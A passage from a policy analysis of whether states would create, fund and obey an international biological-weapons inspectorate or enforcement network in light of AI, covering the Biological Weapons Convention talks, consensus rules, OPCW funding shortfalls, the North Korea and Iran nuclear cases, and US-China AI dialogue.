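In the second row, a gain of one-fifth for trained people adds as much danger as a threefold gain for untrained people. In the third row, untrained people account for most of the added danger because AI has also led more of them to try. Trials measure how AI changes the chance of success, but nobody has a good measure of how it changes the number of attempts. The table also counts every success equally, although a state could probably do far more damage with a weapon than an amateur could.

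On present evidence, the last view looks strongest for the near future. Trained people did better on written tasks in Anthropic's 2026 tests, specialists made the working AI-designed viruses, and state-linked laboratories are already using the models. But researchers have tested novices only with old models, so a single good trial could change this assessment.

### What each answer means for the two kinds of body

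If AI soon gives novices the means to attack, an Interpol-type network becomes more valuable, while the value of an inspectorate hardly changes. More attackers would also make warnings more reliable. In the earlier example of pooled signals, about 1 in 320 people who showed all five signals was an attacker. With ten times as many attackers, it would be about 1 in 32, which would justify much more police work on each case. But if the network's methods stayed the same, it would also miss ten times as many attackers, so it could not be the only defence.

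If hands-on skill remains the main barrier, AI alone gives little reason to build either body quickly. Police would do better to focus on people who already have the skill, groups that recruit them, and contract laboratories that sell it. They would have fewer people to watch, but most of those people would have lawful reasons for everything they ordered.

If AI helps trained teams and states most, a network like Interpol could still help against a group like Aum, but it could do almost nothing against a government. That strengthens the argument for an IAEA-type body. AI would also make inspectors' work harder, however, because a programme that used it to get by with fewer staff and failed experiments would have fewer defectors and large purchases of the kind that exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

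An inspectorate in that position would need information that AI companies hold. Anthropic argues that developers now see signs of threats that governments and international organisations cannot. When it found the chikungunya project, it could share what it knew with other companies and government authorities, but no international body had the mandate to receive the information, ask the laboratory's government for an explanation and send inspectors.

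## Whether states would accept, fund and obey such a body

Only governments can create that mandate, and they came closest to doing so in 2001, with the draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the text, even with changes.

### How the protocol talks ended

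American officials thought the inspections were too weak to catch a cheat, who could leave a weapons plant off the list of declared sites, yet too intrusive for drug companies and biodefence laboratories. These objections can both be true if inspections burden honest countries much more than dishonest ones. But some of the weakness came from concessions to industry that American companies had sought.

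American officials also feared that developing countries would use the protocol to challenge export controls. Several of these countries wanted it to restrict the Australia Group.

The United States proposed that each country tighten its own criminal laws instead of adopting a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. It still did not support the protocol after the anthrax letters in autumn 2001. On the last day of a review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The members suspended the conference for a year to keep it from collapsing.

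The United States took most of the blame, and some people who followed the talks think several other governments were content to let that happen. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which critics feared would make small stocks look legal. China, Iran and Pakistan were among those that preferred to keep working from an older text full of unresolved disputes. Once the United States rejected the chairman's compromise, none of these governments had to decide whether to accept it.

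Nobody can test this view, but it is somewhat more plausible because none of the protocol's supporters tried to conclude it without the United States. The draft needed only 65 ratifications and did not require the American one, and in 1997 a group of governments had concluded a treaty banning landmines without the United States, Russia or China. The supporters may have cared less about the protocol than they had claimed, or inspections that left out the largest biotechnology industry may have seemed pointless.

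### The present talks

BWC members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group. The group covers seven areas: scientific cooperation and aid, advances in science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that are attacked, and the treaty's organisation and finances.

The group has missed its own deadlines. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and made only modest progress at an extra session in February 2026. After the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

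That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, some refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and the chairman asked what the private consultations had been for. The text still to be agreed also contains some of the hardest disputes.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split over technology transfers between governments that want easier access to biological materials and expertise and governments that want to keep their sovereign right to refuse a sale. Importing countries cite the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Exporters reply that they must be able to stop a sale that might contribute to a weapon. In August, delegates settled part of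 a paragraph on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had agreed, and left the rest open. A new agency that limited sales of DNA synthesisers or access to biological AI tools would face the same argument.

Even if states adopted the whole draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It would create two bodies, one to coordinate aid and cooperation and one to give scientific advice, and set up another working group on verification. Delegates still disagree about whether that group may discuss legally binding measures.

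As of 4 December 2026, the working group's final session was scheduled for 7–11 December in Geneva (UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). The group is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027. The chairman has warned that the conference may need to put some measures into effect at once, because the next one is not until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but said that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

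### How one country can block the rest

The working group decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. On the last evening of a session in December 2024, a single member blocked a year's progress.

The rule is demanding even if each government is very likely to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the treaty's 189 members has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.99^189, or about 15 percent. In practice, agreement is more likely than this because governments influence one another and those with mild objections usually stay silent. But staying silent also lets a government hide behind another country's objection, as some may have done in 2001.

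CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of countries broadly support the draft's direction. A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC. But the United States alone objected to letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, pay into the proposed aid fund, and it alone opposed a compromise on the geographical balance of scientific advisers.

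Talks on autonomous weapons ran into a similar problem. In October 2026, 163 countries backed negotiations on an agreement to regulate them. The following month, a conference that works by consensus approved two years of work on an "instrument" but gave no mandate for a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Majority voting could get rules for biological inspections adopted, but it could not make a suspected country join. In 1996, for example, India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including India and the United States, have not.

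### Support for Kazakhstan's agency

Kazakhstan's proposed International Agency for Biological Security (IABS) has broad but weak support. On 4 November 2024 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution that mentioned the agency, without a vote. Kazakhstan submitted the draft with Kiribati, Kyrgyzstan, Saudi Arabia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and also received encouraging responses from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and a group within the Non-Aligned Movement.

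The resolution only encouraged the working group to consider measures "including the possibility" of an international organisation. A government could let that pass without wanting the organisation to exist, so The Trench goes too far in concluding that all states have accepted the need for one.

Several governments expressed reservations at the time. The European Union, also speaking for five candidate countries, thought it premature to endorse one design before the working group had finished. Switzerland and Singapore also wanted BWC members to settle the matter in Geneva. The United States, then under the Biden administration, had a similar reservation but said it envisaged a self-governing organisation to support the treaty, separate from the health agencies. The Trump administration has since questioned the words "legally-binding" in the working group's draft, although President Trump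 called for an AI verification system.

The Trench also points out that BWC members are now building separate mechanisms that someone would later have to combine into one institution. It forecasts that this work will continue beyond the 2027 review conference and probably beyond the 2032 one. On that timetable, an agency with inspectors could not be working before the mid-2030s, and AI will have changed a great deal by then.

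### The dispute over the Secretary-General's Mechanism

Governments also disagree about the UN's existing procedure for investigating alleged attacks. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia and 17 other countries called on the Secretary-General on 20 October 2026 to organise a review of the procedure's rules. China, Iran, Belarus and Venezuela signed the statement. Kazakhstan, whose proposed agency would support the same investigations, also signed.

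The signatories argue that science and the threat, including terrorism, have changed since the General Assembly approved the rules in 1990. 闫 (2026) notes in *中俄等18国发表联合声明* that experts revised some of the technical appendices in 2007. China has taken an active part in the Mechanism by nominating experts and laboratories and by leading tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024.

The case for reviewing the Mechanism's rules is partly reasonable, since they predate modern DNA sequencing and AI. The Secretary-General can now open an investigation without asking the Security Council. Opponents of a review, including many Western governments, fear that a renegotiation might give the Council or the accused government a say. In 2020 the First Committee voted down a Russian draft resolution on the Mechanism. The UN could reduce the risk to the Secretary-General's authority by asking experts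 to update only the technical appendices, as they did in 2007.

### Who would pay

The BWC's support unit is tiny compared with the organisations that people want to copy. The table's figures are rounded and come from different recent years, except the OPCW's budget, which is for 2026.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 2,500 | More than €400 million, well over a third of it for safeguards |
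| Interpol | More than 1,000, including police on loan from members | €150–200 million |
| OPCW | About 500 | €83 million |
| BWC support unit | 4 | About $2 million, including the cost of meetings |

The 2001 protocol's organisation would have had about 250 staff. At the OPCW's cost per employee, it would need about €42 million a year. If the United States paid the same share as it owes the OPCW, it would pay about €8.5 million, a very small sum for a government that size.

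States may still not pay for a body they can afford. In November 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The main cause was unpaid American contributions. By October the United States had paid 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, and Dallafior planned to pause operations in December.

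The pause could delay the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities have found large undeclared stocks since Bashar al-Assad lost power in 2024. The weapons expert Gregory Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, also reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department itself has described two of the affected agencies as directly advancing American security.

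A biological agency would be even easier to deprive of money, because it would have no record of success to justify its funding. It could rely on voluntary contributions, but then donors could choose its priorities. The working group has already accepted this trade-off for the aid fund, which it originally discussed financing through compulsory contributions before moving to voluntary ones in search of consensus. If the American objection to outside donors prevails, the fund will also lose the European Union's money, and the Netherlands has indicated that it would then be unlikely to contribute on its own.

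### Whether governments obey: North Korea

Even a well-funded agency needs governments to act on what it finds. In each of the IAEA's two hardest cases, a member state stopped cooperating.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It claimed to have separated plutonium only once, and only a small amount. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so more than once, so it might be hiding some of the material. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

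North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring for about eight years. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Board referred the case to the Security Council a month later, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea now has dozens of nuclear weapons.

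The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Article XIII of the Biological Weapons Convention contains almost the same right. A government that expected biological inspectors to find something could therefore withdraw, as North Korea did from the nuclear treaty, although leaving would itself alert other states.

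### Whether governments obey: Iran

Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but keeps inspectors away from the sites that matter most. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board demanded urgent access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). The Board referred Iran in September.

At the Board's next meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for about 18 months and could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any of it.

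Iran blames the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 for the disruption to IAEA inspections. With Russia and China, it insisted that inspections could fully resume only once attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible assurances against new ones (Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from a channel run by Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally). The four Western powers replied that no technical obstacle prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return. Later that month, President Trump said he was inclined to strike Iran after the New Year if it did not reach a deal (Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026)).

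Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, also questioned whether attackers could use information from inspections to choose targets (Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*). This argument gives Iran an excuse to hide material, but the same fear could affect declarations to a biological inspectorate. These would list a country's most sensitive laboratories, and a government that expected an attack might leave some out even if their work was lawful. Iran has already raised the issue in the BWC talks, submitting a paper in August on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

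### Failure, or warning and delay

This record can be read as a failure by the IAEA. North Korea built nuclear weapons after inspectors had caught it cheating, and Iran accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to bomb grade while inspectors measured the stockpile. In both cases the Security Council was slow or divided. A government that wants a biological weapon could reasonably conclude that it would survive being exposed.

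The other reading is that an inspectorate gives warning and buys time, and that governments are responsible for using both. Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium about 14 years before its first nuclear test. The 440-kilogram figure exists because IAEA inspectors were in Iran until the attacks. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Inspections are only part of the reason. Alliances and export controls also helped, and many governments never wanted the bomb.

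The second reading fits the evidence better, but it supports a biological agency less than advocates might hope. Such an agency would depend on the same divided Security Council to punish violators, and because it would lack measurements like the IAEA's, a suspect's allies could more easily dismiss its warnings.

### What the United States and China could do together

The United States and China might still agree to exchange warnings even if the Security Council's members cannot agree on punishment. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

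The channel would suit a narrow problem, such as a company discovering that someone in the other country was using its model to design a dangerous virus. Officials could pass on the warning without accusing the other government, and both governments have reason to stop a terrorist. In the dialogue, they could also compare how they test models for biological risks and agree on which results should prompt a call. Neither side would have to admit inspectors or hand over a model for any of this.

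The channel would help much less if the suspect worked for one of the two governments. Each government would wonder whether a question about a laboratory was an attempt to gather intelligence, and the one that received the warning could deny everything. Either government could also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

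A month before the summit, the United States and China could not agree even on voluntary biosecurity guidance. At the BWC session in August, the United States proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. China had wanted the BWC's members to endorse the guidelines and would accept no wording weaker than "acknowledge". The dispute was small, but a dialogue that could settle it would be a better sign than another general statement about AI.

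### Starting without everyone

States cooperate more easily when an organisation decides by vote and requires little of its members, as Interpol does. Interpol's General Assembly can expand work on biological crime by majority, without a treaty change. A majority vote is not enough to start an inspectorate, because inspectors need a government's consent to enter its territory, but a smaller group of states could start other parts of the work.

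Nuclear controls offer precedents. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries met in London to agree on common export rules. Their group now has 48 members, each of which enforces the rules through its own law. The test-ban treaty that India blocked is not in force, but it has a working organisation in Vienna. Member governments pay for a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

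Countries with large DNA industries could follow the London model and agree on common rules for screening and imports. Willing governments could also fund a permanent core staff for the Secretary-General's Mechanism without consensus among BWC members, so that investigators would be ready if an attack came before negotiations ended.

Some BWC delegates are wondering whether to move part of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol if the talks fail. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators could avoid the dispute over trade. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so a body based on it would have the same limit as the Mechanism and could not investigate a laboratory before an attack.

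Countries that already resent the Australia Group would also object to a group of suppliers, which they would see as a second club of rich exporters deciding what they may buy. The founders could partly answer this objection by publishing their criteria, admitting any country that met them, and paying for training and screening software in poorer countries. But founding the group during the BWC talks could still give opponents a reason to block the talks.

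Several governments have also voluntarily opened their laboratories to one another. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work. Russia did not take part and kept making the accusation. Such visits build skill and may reassure friendly governments, but a voluntary group will mostly inspect countries its members do not suspect. Such a group could do more against individuals, who may need to buy DNA from a supplier in a member country even if their own government has refused to join.
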